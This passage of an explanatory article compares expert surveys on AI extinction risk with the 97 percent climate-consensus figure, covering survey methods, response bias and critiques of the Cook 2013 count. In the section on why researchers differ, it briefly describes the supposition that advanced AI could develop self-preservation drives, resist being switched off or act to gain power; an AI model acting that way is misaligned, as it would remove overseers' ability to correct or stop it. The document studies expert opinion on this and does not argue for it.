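A respondent who writes 0 may mean "impossible" or "less than half a percent", and no formula can determine which. About a quarter of the answers in 2022 were zero, so a geometric mean of their odds would depend heavily on the analyst's guess about what those zeros meant. Whichever way of combining the answers is most accurate, the quartiles are better for judging whether experts agree, because they show the spread.

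### Testing the claims of agreement

"Experts agree" can mean that the risk is not negligible, that it is about 5 to 10 percent, or that society should do more about it. If consensus requires at least nine in ten researchers to agree, none of these claims clearly qualifies, though some come closer than others.

The claim that the risk is not negligible has the most support when the threshold is low. The lower quartile in 2024 was 1 percent, so at least three quarters of the answers were 1 percent or higher. The exact share depends on how many people answered exactly 1 percent, and it could be high enough for a consensus that the risk is at least 1 percent. The answers of zero in 2022 are a reason to doubt this, although they came from a different question. Support falls to 51 percent of respondents at a threshold of 10 percent and 26 percent at 25 percent.

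The surveyed researchers do not agree that the risk is about 5 to 10 percent. In 2024, about a quarter of the answers were 1 percent or lower and another quarter were 25 percent or higher. The rest fell between those values, a much wider range than 5 to 10 percent. The median is within the range that newspapers quote, but at least half of the researchers gave an answer outside it.

In 2024, 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, which is a large majority but well short of nine in ten. The question made it easy to say yes, since it mentioned nothing that society would have to give up. The result was less clear in 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked respondents to compare a safety problem with other problems in AI. They described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want.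 While 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems.

The researchers were much more divided over the pace of AI development. In 2024, 34 percent preferred a slower pace and 34 percent a faster one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 percent in a year, according to Portfolio. If 72 percent wanted more safety research and 63 percent preferred the current pace or a faster one, at least 35 percent must have held both views, so citing the 72 percent as support for slowing down miscounts a large part of the field. Even the 34 percent who preferred a slower pace did not necessarily want a law to enforce it, because the question was about what would make them optimistic.

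In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, as the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's article, which seems to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. With so few respondents, the sampling error is roughly 10 points either way, so the 40 percent is not clearly higher than the 34 percent in 2024. About 64 percent considered it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI will become a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5 percent expected AI to have a good effect in the long run and 29 percent a bad one.

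People who want more safety research may want different kinds of it. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts each chose, from 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for the period to 2030. If they had chosen at random, 12.5 percent would have picked each risk. Only 26.8 percent picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5 percent picked the second, the concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus".

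### Why researchers differ

Seniority explains little of the disagreement. In 2023, 56 percent of researchers whose work had at least 10,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5 percent, close to the share for all respondents. Among the seniority groups that Grace and colleagues list, the share ranged from 48 percent for researchers with 20 or more years in their field to 62 percent for those with at least 100 citations. The groups differ by at most 14 points, while researchers within each group split roughly in half.

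Where researchers had studied and how much they had thought about the subject mattered somewhat more. On the extinction-or-disempowerment questions, the median was 10 percent among those who had been undergraduates in Asia and 5 percent among those who had been undergraduates in North America or Europe. The median was higher, at 9 percent, among people who had thought a lot about the subject. These differences of a few points between medians can't explain answers that range from 0 to more than 70 percent.

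Beliefs about what future AI will be like may explain more. Field (2025) studied these beliefs directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, where "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, but also doctoral students, personal contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship. The 111 who replied, about a tenth, rated how well they knew certain technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

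Respondents who thought that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that people can always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". The opposite outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the sample, 37 percent agreed that future AI will be a tool without goals, and 51 percent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge.

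Two researchers who disagree about this could easily arrive at 0 and 50 percent without either mishandling probabilities. The larger AI Impacts survey also shows such disagreement. In 2023, about 650 respondents estimated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043, and they were far from unanimous on every trait, including whether such systems would act to gain power.

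However, Field grouped beliefs rather than people. The correlations show which opinions tend to occur together, but not that researchers fall into two camps with nobody in between. Some respondents clearly combined both outlooks. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so if the same people answered both, at least 20 percent agreed with both. Agreement with the nine statements also can't be converted into a probability, so the survey can't show how much of the spread in the AI Impacts answers comes from these outlooks.

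Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. The survey asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent of respondents knew a fair amount or more about it, and 63 percent had at most heard of the term. People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in those answers.

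The contrast looks sharper for "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of those who knew this concept well, 15 percent thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the 15 percent probably represents only about four people. Some of those who knew the concept were professional safety researchers, who may have entered the field because they were already worried. The breakdown by occupation is consistent with a total of 86 people, including eight who worked on safety, so a few specialists could have produced much of the difference.

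Sceptics can also attribute the disagreement to other people's misunderstanding. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of the 671 respondents asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

Field tested the effect of information by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three, including one by Russell, warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 of the 111 reached the final part of the survey. If a lack of information were the main reason for scepticism, one might expect the warnings to have had a clearer effect, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test of views formed over years of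 work.

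## How the 97 percent climate figure was made

The best-known source of the 97 percent figure is a literature count, *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013). It classified the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers by the position they took and reported the share on each side. Other researchers have arrived at 97 percent by surveying scientists, so the figure can describe either papers or people.

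### How the team counted

Volunteers for Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against mainstream climate science, rated the papers. In March 2012 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic journals, for articles from 1991 to 2011 on the topics "global warming" or "global climate change". After an update in May they had 12,465 papers. They removed 186 that were not peer-reviewed, 288 that were not about climate and 47 that had no abstract.

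The volunteers then placed each abstract on a scale with seven levels:

1. It says that humans are the main cause of recent global warming.
2. It says that humans are causing warming, without saying how much.
3. It implies that humans are causing warming.
4. It takes no position on the cause, or calls the cause uncertain.
5. It implies that humans have had little effect.
6. It rejects or plays down the human role, without giving an amount.
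7. It says that humans cause less than half of the warming.

Level 3 is broad. It includes abstracts that call soil carbon storage important for mitigating climate change, because storing carbon would make little sense if emissions did not warm the planet.

A web system assigned each abstract to two raters at random and showed them only the title and text, not the authors, journal or date. Twelve of the 24 raters did more than 97 percent of the ratings. At first, 33 percent of the endorsement ratings conflicted. The raters could then compare their reasons, still anonymously, and change their ratings, which reduced the conflicts to 16 percent. A third person settled the rest.

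The team reread a random sample of 1,000 level 4 abstracts to separate those that did not mention the cause of warming from those that described it as uncertain. The published total of 40 uncertain abstracts is probably an estimate from that sample, since a rate of 5 per 1,000 would give 40 for the whole level.

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
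|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Takes no position | 7,930 | 66.4% | not counted |
| Rejects | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Calls the cause uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The famous figure leaves out the 7,930 silent abstracts:

3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 3,896 / 4,014 = 97.1 percent.

Of the abstracts that took a position on the cause of global warming, 97 percent stated or implied that humans are causing it. Shortening this to "97 percent of climate papers" is wrong, because two thirds of the abstracts took no position. "97 percent of climate scientists" is wrong too, because the figure counts papers rather than people. Cook and colleagues also counted authors, and found that 98.4 percent of those whose abstracts took a position had endorsed human-caused warming, but they got this figure by reading abstracts rather than by asking the authors.

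The team also e-mailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers on the same scale, this time judging the full text. It received 1,200 replies, a response rate of 14 percent, close to that of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. After excluding unsuitable papers, the team had ratings for 2,142 papers from 1,189 authors.

| The same 2,142 papers | Volunteers' rating of the abstract | Authors' rating of the paper |
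|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 791 (36.9%) | 1,342 (62.7%) |
| No position or uncertain | 1,339 (62.5%) | 761 (35.5%) |
| Rejects | 12 (0.6%) | 39 (1.8%) |

Among the 1,381 papers that took a position according to their authors, 97.2 percent endorsed human-caused warming. The close match with 97.1 percent is partly luck, because the volunteers had found 791 endorsements and 12 rejections in the abstracts of these papers, or 98.5 percent endorsement. The authors, rating the full papers, reported more endorsements but also more than three times as many rejections. Their ratings still support the main result, because rejections remained rare.

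### Other counts and surveys

The 2013 study extended a smaller count by the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, which *Science* published in 2004. Oreskes wanted to know whether official reports and statements by scientific societies were playing down legitimate dissent. She sorted 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 into six categories and found none that rejected the consensus position. She counted 75 percent as endorsing it, assuming that papers about the effects of climate change or ways to limit it accept that humans are causing it.

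Cook's team repeated her search and applied its own stricter rules to the 894 results. Like her, it found no papers that rejected the consensus on human-caused warming, but it counted only 28 percent as endorsing it. The share of papers counted as taking a position therefore depends heavily on the rules for reading them.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, extended the count to papers added to the database from 2012 to November 2020. They searched for "climate change" as well as the two phrases used in the 2013 study, found 88,125 papers and rated a random 3,000. They removed 282 that were not about climate, and four of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical. Their headline figure of 99.85 percent counts every paper that took no position as part of the consensus. Leaving those papers out, as the 2013 study did, gives 99.53 percent,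 which is the fairer figure to compare with 97.1 percent.

The team also looked for sceptical papers they might have missed. A program identified words that had appeared unusually often in the sceptical papers of the 2013 study, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and scored all 88,125 papers for them. The team read the 1,000 abstracts with the highest scores and found 28 that were sceptical. Three more from the random sample brought the known total to 31, although there may be others.

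Surveys of people have produced similar percentages from much smaller groups. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take a two-minute online survey, and 3,146 of them, about 31 percent, took part. They reported in 2009 that 82 percent of respondents agreed that human activity is a significant factor in changing global temperatures. The often-quoted 97 percent comes from 79 specialists who named climate science as their field and had published mostly on climate change in recent years. Of the 77 who answered the question, 75 said yes. With so few answers, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 91 to 99 percent. Among economic geologists, 48 of 103 agreed.

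Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, surveyed the same kind of group about ten years later. They invited 10,929 people and received 2,780 responses. They checked how many climate papers the self-described experts had published, and did not rely on self-description alone. Of 153 confirmed experts, 98.7 percent said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, a stronger statement than the 2009 survey's. Everyone with at least 20 climate papers from 2015 to 2019 agreed.

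In *Expert credibility in climate change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) also arrived at about 97 percent, but they took researchers' views from signed public statements on climate change rather than from a literature count or a questionnaire. They combined these statements with publication and citation data on 1,372 climate researchers. Of the 200 who had published most on climate, 97 to 98 percent accepted the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The sample excludes scientists who never sign public statements, so it is the least direct measure of what the profession believes.

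| Study | What the figure describes | Statement about warming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 928 abstracts | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of it in the last 50 years | 75% endorsed, none rejected |
| Doran and Zimmerman | 77 climate specialists | Human activity is a significant factor | 97.4% |
| Anderegg and colleagues | 200 most-published signatories | Greenhouse gases caused most of it since about 1950 | 97–98% |
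| Cook and colleagues | 4,014 abstracts with a position | Humans are causing it | 97.1% |
| Lynas and colleagues | 849 abstracts with a position | Humans are causing it | 99.5% |
| Myers and colleagues | 153 confirmed experts | It is mostly due to human activity | 98.7% |

In *Consensus on consensus* (2016), Cook, Oreskes and other researchers behind several of these studies compared their results and concluded that 90 to 100 percent of publishing climate scientists accept human-caused warming. That range comes from six studies by members of this group, which is a reason for some caution. Their table also includes lower figures from other researchers. In a 1991 Gallup poll, 67 percent of scientists working on global warming thought human-caused warming was already happening. Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch found 40 percent agreement in 1996 and 53 percent in 2003, and Bray found about 83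 percent in 2008.

*Consensus on consensus* attributes the Bray and von Storch results to loose selection of experts and ambiguous questions. Some of the increase may also be real, since the evidence grew stronger over those years. In the surveys after 2008 that the table breaks down by expertise, 89 to 97 percent of scientists who publish on climate agreed. Agreement was usually lower among scientists in other fields, so including more of them lowers the percentage.

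### What to do with silent papers

The 2013 figure depends most on the decision to leave out the two thirds of abstracts that stated no position on the consensus. Support is 32.6 percent if they all count as failing to endorse it and 99 percent if they all count as agreeing. According to *Consensus on consensus*, the economist Richard Tol, the study's most persistent academic critic, effectively counted these abstracts as rejections in one analysis and arrived at values below 35 percent.

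Cook and his co-authors reply that researchers rarely restate what everyone in their field accepts. They cite the geochemist James Powell, who pointed out that Tol's method would also find no consensus on plate tectonics, because nearly all current papers in that field would count as taking no position. The example shows that researchers can agree on something without stating it in their papers, but it doesn't show that this is true of the climate researchers whose papers took no position.

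The authors' ratings give more direct evidence. Where the volunteers had found no position in an abstract, authors rated 53.8 percent of the full papers, or about 720, as endorsing human-caused warming. Authors rated only 39 papers in the whole sample as rejecting it, so at most 39 of the papers with no position in the abstract can have done so. If the authors who replied are typical, papers with such abstracts endorsed human-caused warming at least 18 times as often as they rejected it.

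Lynas and colleagues prefer to count papers that take no position on the cause of climate change as agreeing that humans cause it. They think it very unlikely that sceptical researchers would repeatedly publish on the effects of climate change without ever questioning its cause. This argument is persuasive for papers on effects, but less so for a paper on measuring polar ice thickness by radar, where there is no need to mention the cause. Leaving out papers that take no position is the most defensible of the three choices, provided that writers mention the exclusion when they quote the result.

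### Strong and weak endorsements

Cook and colleagues describe the consensus as the view that humans are very likely causing most of the current warming. But only level 1 of their scale requires an abstract to state this. A scientist who thinks humans cause 30 percent of the warming could write an abstract that belongs at level 2 or 3, and it would count toward the 97.1 percent.

A manuscript that Ikon London Magazine reposted claims that the study shows "0.3% consensus, not 97.1%", and the climatologist David Legates and colleagues have made a similar argument. These critics get 0.3 percent by counting only the abstracts they accept as explicitly saying that humans cause most of the warming, then dividing by all 11,944 abstracts, including those that state no position.

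The same arithmetic would make almost any view look rare, because few abstracts say how much humans contributed. In the random sample that Lynas and colleagues rated, 19 of the 2,718 climate abstracts said humans were the main cause (0.7 percent), and one said they caused less than half (0.04 percent). Of the 20 that addressed the amount, 95 percent agreed with the consensus. The critics' figure therefore doesn't measure support for the view that humans caused most of the warming, though they are right that 97.1 percent doesn't either.

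Surveys are better suited to the question because researchers can ask every respondent whether the warming is mostly human-caused. *Consensus on consensus* summarises a 2013 survey of American Meteorological Society members. Among climate scientists who mainly publish on climate, 78 percent said the warming of the past 150 years was mostly human-caused, another 10 percent said humans and nature had contributed equally, and 5 percent accepted some human contribution. A writer could therefore report 78, 88 or 93 percent agreement from the same group, depending on which answers counted as agreement. Bart Verheggen and colleagues found in 2012 that about 90 percent of respondents with more than ten climate papers regarded greenhouse gases as the main cause. The 98.7 percent in the 2021 survey suggests that the stronger claim now has nearly as much support as the weaker one.

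### Errors and bias among the raters

The volunteers accepted human-caused warming, so they may have read ambiguous abstracts as endorsements. Cook and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that scientific caution may have had the opposite effect, leading volunteers to choose "no position". Their comparison of the abstract ratings with the authors' ratings showed that the volunteers had counted too few endorsements. But the authors' ratings also contained more rejections, so the comparison cannot rule out a small bias in the percentage.

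Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, argued more broadly that the sample was unrepresentative and contained many irrelevant papers, that the ratings were inconsistent, and that the team had not released enough data for others to check the results. He attributed the slight rise in endorsement over time to a change in the mix of papers rather than in opinion. He also took the difference between the volunteers' and the authors' ratings as evidence that the data were invalid, but the authors were judging whole papers, so some difference was to be expected.

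Tol and Cook's team differed over the percentage by only a few points, and Tol did not dispute that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming. In *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2014), the team argued that his slightly lower figure came from a calculation error that created about 300 nonexistent rejections. Adding 300 rejections to the original count would still leave the consensus at about 90 percent. The team also reported that settling the raters' disagreements had raised the result by less than 0.2 percentage points.

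Tol returned to the subject in *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016), objecting that the 2013 paper did not test for systematic differences between raters or explain how the team kept them independent. He added that answering such questions would establish the study as "our best estimate of the consensus". *Consensus on consensus* replies that none of these points affects the calculated percentage.

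Later work gives some support to the complaint about the sample. The 2013 search phrases would have missed most of the sceptical papers that Lynas and colleagues found, so the earlier count may have left some out. But the wider search also found far more papers of every other kind, and the share that endorsed human-caused warming was higher. Because different people rated the papers, this result also makes it less likely that bias among the Skeptical Science volunteers created the consensus.

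### Whether papers are the right thing to count

A literature count gives a paper on insulating houses the same weight as one on the physics of the atmosphere. The insulation researchers may have accepted human-caused warming from other scientists' work, in which case their endorsement adds no independent evidence. This could be common. In the detailed results from Lynas and colleagues, 632 of the 845 climate papers that endorsed human-caused warming, or about three quarters, dealt with the effects of climate change or ways to reduce emissions.

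In the same results, 212 papers on climate measurements, models, basic climate science and past climates endorse human-caused warming and four reject it, which is 98 percent endorsement. The objection is therefore sound in principle, but limiting the count to these papers changes the figure very little. Surveys that sort respondents by expertise support the same conclusion, since agreement is generally higher among those with more expertise.

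In *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (2017), Warren Pearce and colleagues questioned whether publicising the figure is worthwhile, rather than whether it is accurate. They argued that campaigns to defend a minimal claim such as "humans cause global warming" distract from harder questions about values and policy, which a percentage of scientists does little to answer. Someone can accept the 97 percent and still not know how fast to cut emissions or who should pay.

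Supporters of the counts answer that opponents of climate policy have made an issue of whether scientists agree. According to *Consensus on consensus*, the most common argument in opinion articles against mainstream climate science from 2007 to 2010 was that no scientific consensus existed. In 1991, the Western Fuels Association, an American coal-supply cooperative, spent $510,000 on a campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

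### Why scientists publicise the figure

Many people think climate scientists are more divided than they are, and researchers call this the consensus gap. In a 2015 survey of Americans, only 12 percent put agreement among climate scientists above 90 percent. In Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, Cook says the gap is important because people will see a need to act if they believe scientists agree on the cause of warming, but will prefer to wait if scientists seem divided.

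Psychologists have tested the idea by comparing people who were told about the consensus with people who weren't. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) studied 1,104 Americans and found that raising people's estimates of scientific agreement changed their own beliefs about climate change. They call perceived agreement a "gateway belief" because it seems to lead to other beliefs. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) found that giving a number raised estimates of agreement more than a statement without one, which helps explain why campaigners say "97 percent" rather than "nearly all".

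The effect can also work in reverse. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two studies in which Americans had read misinformation about climate change. It found that the misinformation lowered their estimates of the consensus, which in turn reduced their support for public action.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test so far, with 10,527 participants on six continents. Before the experiment, 72 percent of them underestimated the consensus, and the average estimate across the whole sample was 12 percentage points too low. Each participant then read a message stating the 97 percent consensus, a message stating it and adding that 88 percent of climate experts regard climate change as a crisis, or a control message with neither figure.

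The researchers report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. For the 97 percent message, compared with the control, they found:

- 0.47 for people's estimates of scientific agreement
- 0.10 for belief that humans are the main cause of climate change
- 0.06 for belief that climate change is real
- 0.05 for worry about it
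- 0.02 for support for public action

A d of 0.47 means that a randomly chosen person who read the message would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one from the control group about 63 percent of the time. A d of 0.10 corresponds to about 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Participants had just read the correct answer, so part of the large first effect may be memory.

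The message changed perceptions of the consensus more among people on the political right and those with little trust in climate scientists. These groups started with lower estimates, so they had more room to change. This is evidence against the worry that such messages make sceptical readers more sceptical. But the samples were not representative of their countries. About two thirds of participants had a university degree, and the number per country ranged from nine in Lebanon to 634 in Germany.

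Adding the 88 percent figure made no difference to worry, support for action or belief that climate change is a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that people already knew roughly what that figure was, or that 88 percent may be too low to convince them, because even slight disagreement among scientists can weaken a message. Cook hopes to increase support for public action, but the evidence for that effect is mixed. Some American studies have found one, but the 27-country study found weak evidence against it, and Većkalov and colleagues conclude that a single message is probably not enough to change people's views on major policies.

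## Comparing the AI and climate figures on the same terms

The two percentages in a sentence such as "97 percent of climate scientists agree on warming, and AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction" measure different things. The table compares the best-known source of each.

| | 97 percent | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Literature count by Cook and colleagues, 2013 | AI Impacts survey, December 2024 |
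| What the researchers counted | 4,014 abstracts that took a position | 1,489 answers from researchers |
| Subject | The cause of warming that has already happened | An event that has never happened |
| Kind of number | Share that accepts a statement | Middle answer in a ranked list of probabilities |
| Main gap | Papers that took no position | Researchers who did not reply |

The difference between counting papers and surveying people matters least. Skeptical Science's *Bart Verheggen Interview* mentions a survey of climatologists and the 2013 count of papers a few lines apart, and both figures are 97 percent, so a reader who mixes them up is barely misled. Confusing a share with a probability, or a finding about the past with a forecast, is a more serious mistake.

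### Agreement and likelihood

The share of experts who accept a statement is 100 percent when they all accept it, but a median probability can take any value when everyone gives the same estimate. If the median rose from 10 to 97 percent, the typical researcher would consider extinction far more likely, but researchers would not necessarily agree with each other more.

Uncertainty and disagreement can both be large. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separated each expert's own uncertainty in forecasting AI progress from the disagreement between experts. Across all questions, each accounted for about half of the total variation.

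A similar calculation is possible for AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment. It treats the catastrophe as an event that happens with the probability given by a 2023 respondent picked at random. The mean answer was 16.2 percent, so the variance of the outcome is 0.162 × 0.838, or about 0.136. The standard deviation of the answers was 23 percentage points, so the variance between researchers is 0.23², or about 0.053. Disagreement therefore makes up about 39 percent of the total variance (0.053 / 0.136), and the researchers' own uncertainty makes up the rest.

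### Turning the AI answers into shares

Comparing AI researchers with climate scientists requires a statement that AI researchers could accept or reject. The closest match to "humans are causing global warming" would be "AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad". Someone who accepts that statement in the ordinary sense should give it a probability above 50 percent.

In 2022, only 50 of the 559 people (9 percent) who answered the "extremely bad" question gave that outcome a chance of 50 percent or more. The other 91 percent thought it less likely than not. In 2023, Grace and colleagues report, only about one in ten put the chance at 25 percent or more. On this question, then, the view closest to a consensus was that the worst outcome probably won't happen. A researcher could hold this view without thinking AI is safe, since someone who gives extinction a 20 percent chance is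 also in the majority.

Weaker statements about the risk have more support. In the next table, the 2024 figures come from Portfolio, except the one for the 1 percent threshold, which follows from the lower quartile that Hanania gives. The 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues.

| Statement | Share who accept it | Answers collected |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment is at least 25% likely | 26% | 2024 |
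| Extinction or disempowerment is at least 10% likely | 51% | 2024 |
| An "extremely bad" outcome is at least 5% likely | 58% | 2023 |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 72% | 2024 |
| Extinction or disempowerment is at least 1% likely | at least 75% | 2024 |
| Some leading AI systems in 2043 are likely to talk like a human expert on most topics | 81% | 2023 |
| Some leading AI systems in 2043 are likely to find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82% | 2023 |
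| False information spread with AI deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% | 2023 |

Among the statements about extinction, only the one with the 1 percent threshold might approach 97 percent. The highest known share is for a statement about deepfakes and other false information.

A survey of a whole field may rarely find 97 percent agreement on anything. Almost one in five of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 did not think it likely that any leading system would talk like a human expert on most topics within twenty years. In the best-known survey of climate scientists, the 97 percent figure came from 77 specialists. Among all the Earth scientists surveyed, 82 percent agreed that human activity is a significant factor in climate change. Machine learning authors are a broad group, so 82 percent is the fairer standard for them. The shares of AI researchers who gave extinction or something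 similar a 5 or 10 percent chance are still well below that.

### What missing replies could do to each figure

Scientists who rated their own papers for Cook's team also arrived at 97 percent, but only 14 percent of those invited replied, a rate similar to that of the AI Impacts surveys. It might seem inconsistent to trust their ratings but doubt the AI surveys for their low response rate.

The formula for uneven replies shows why it isn't. If supporters of a view are k times as likely to reply as other people, their share p in the survey and their true share t are related by

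t / (1 − t) = (1/k) × p / (1 − p).

Each side compares the number of people who hold the view with the number who don't. An observed 97 percent means about 32 people who hold the view for every one who doesn't. If k is 3, the true ratio is a third of that, about 11 to 1, which is still 92 percent. With the same k, an observed 51 percent, or 1.04 to 1, falls to 0.35 to 1, or 26 percent.

| How much likelier the view's supporters were to reply | Observed 97% | Observed 51% |
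|---|---|---|
| equally likely | 97% | 51% |
| 2 times | 94% | 34% |
| 3 times | 92% | 26% |
| 10 times | 76% | 9% |
| point at which the majority disappears | about 32 times | about 1.04 times |

The same bias takes 5 points off the climate figure and 25 off the AI figure. The 97 percent who accept human-caused warming would represent a minority of scientists only if that group were more than 32 times as likely to reply as those who reject it. The 51 percent in the AI figure would represent a minority if their group were just over 4 percent more likely to reply than the rest. A low response rate is therefore a much bigger problem for a claim about a narrow majority.

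A high share among respondents does not prove consensus by itself. If 97 percent of respondents hold a view and only 14 percent of those invited reply, the true share could in theory be anywhere from 14 to over 99 percent. The low end is not credible because it would require a very large bias in who replied. A smaller bias would be enough to make stronger claims about climate scientists false. "At least nine in ten agree" would be false if supporters were more than about 3.6 times as likely to reply as others, and "fewer than one in 20 disagree" would be false at about 1.7 times.

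One survey of climate scientists provides some evidence about the direction of the bias. *Climate science survey questions and responses* (PBL, 2015) presents the answers to a questionnaire that PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, and its partners sent to about 6,550 people in 2012. The first question drew 1,868 answers, a response rate of 28.5 percent. The surveyors had deliberately included about 200 people who had signed public statements against mainstream climate science. These signatories made up almost 5 percent of respondents, or about 90 people, so roughly 45 percent of them replied, compared with about 28 percent of everyone else.

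Committed sceptics were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to take part. Scientists with private doubts may behave differently, but this result makes it unlikely that enough dissenters avoid such surveys to overturn a 97 percent majority.

The formula also works for papers. Suppose journals were three times as likely to accept a paper that endorses human-caused warming as an equally good paper that rejects it. A literature count of 97 percent would then mean that 92 percent of the papers scientists wrote had endorsed it.

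For AI, differences in response rates could easily overturn the narrow majority but are unlikely to conceal a consensus, so the finding that researchers disagree is more reliable than the median. Worried researchers would have to be about one ninth as likely to reply as the others for nine in ten researchers to be above the 10 percent threshold, and about nine times as likely for nine in ten to be below it.

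### What climate scientists say about the future

The comparison so far has been unfair to the AI researchers, because they were forecasting while the climate scientists were explaining something that had already happened. Climate scientists agree less when they forecast.

In 2024 the Guardian asked scientists who had worked on IPCC reports how much warming they expected this century. It approached every lead author and review editor since 2018 whom it could contact, and 380 of the 843 (45 percent) replied, according to *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024), The Irish Times' reprint of the Guardian's article.

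Carbon Brief's *World’s top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target* reports that almost 80 percent of respondents (77 percent exactly) expected at least 2.5 degrees Celsius of warming above pre-industrial levels, and that only 6 percent thought the world would keep to the agreed limit of 1.5 degrees. Of all respondents, 42 percent expected about 3 degrees or more, so roughly a third expected between 2.5 and 3 degrees, and almost a quarter expected less than 2.5.

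Leading climate scientists thus have no consensus on how warm the world will get, even though their field has the best-known consensus in science. The 77 percent who expect at least 2.5 degrees of warming is also a less secure figure than the 97 percent who agree on the cause. If scientists who expected that much warming were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be 63 percent, and if they were about 3.3 times as likely, there would be no majority. The most worried scientists may well have been more willing to respond to a newspaper known for its climate coverage.

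The climate scientists in the Guardian's survey gave the warming they expected, so one who answered 3 degrees presumably thought that about that much would happen. Most of the worried AI researchers, by contrast, had in mind an outcome they considered unlikely, such as extinction with a 10 percent chance. The 77 percent should therefore be compared with the 9 percent of AI researchers who in 2022 thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not.

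The two groups also disagreed about different things. Nearly all the climate scientists expected warming to exceed the 1.5-degree limit, and they disagreed about how far. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed about whether there was any danger at all. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90 percent of their answers to the general question ran from 0 to 70 percent. Degrees and probabilities have no common scale, so one can't calculate which group was more divided.

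*Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 211 IPCC authors about four possible outcomes. Most doubted that governments will meet the Paris Agreement's aim of holding warming well below 2 degrees, but they were more hopeful that the world will reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in the second half of this century. *Climate experts surveyed for views on future warming* (Lejtenyi, 2024) reports that the respondents expected more than 2 degrees of warming "in the absence of more sustained action".

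That condition makes climate forecasts more like AI forecasts than they first appear. How warm the world gets by 2100 depends partly on elections, energy prices and treaties, and a specialist in ocean currents has no special authority on those. Wynes and colleagues point out that the IPCC explores several emission scenarios without saying how probable each one is. The answer to the AI question also depends on what companies and governments do, so a machine learning researcher has to guess at that.

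Wynes and colleagues also asked the IPCC authors what their peers believed. Respondents tended to think their colleagues' views resembled their own, and those with extreme views seem to have thought they were closer to the average than they were. AI researchers may make the same mistake. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Of these, 44 percent answered "not much", 46 percent "a moderate amount" and only 10 percent "a lot". The forecasts ranged so widely that some of the 44 percent were probably wrong. In both fields, then, an insider's account of what their colleagues believe is a poor substitute for a survey.

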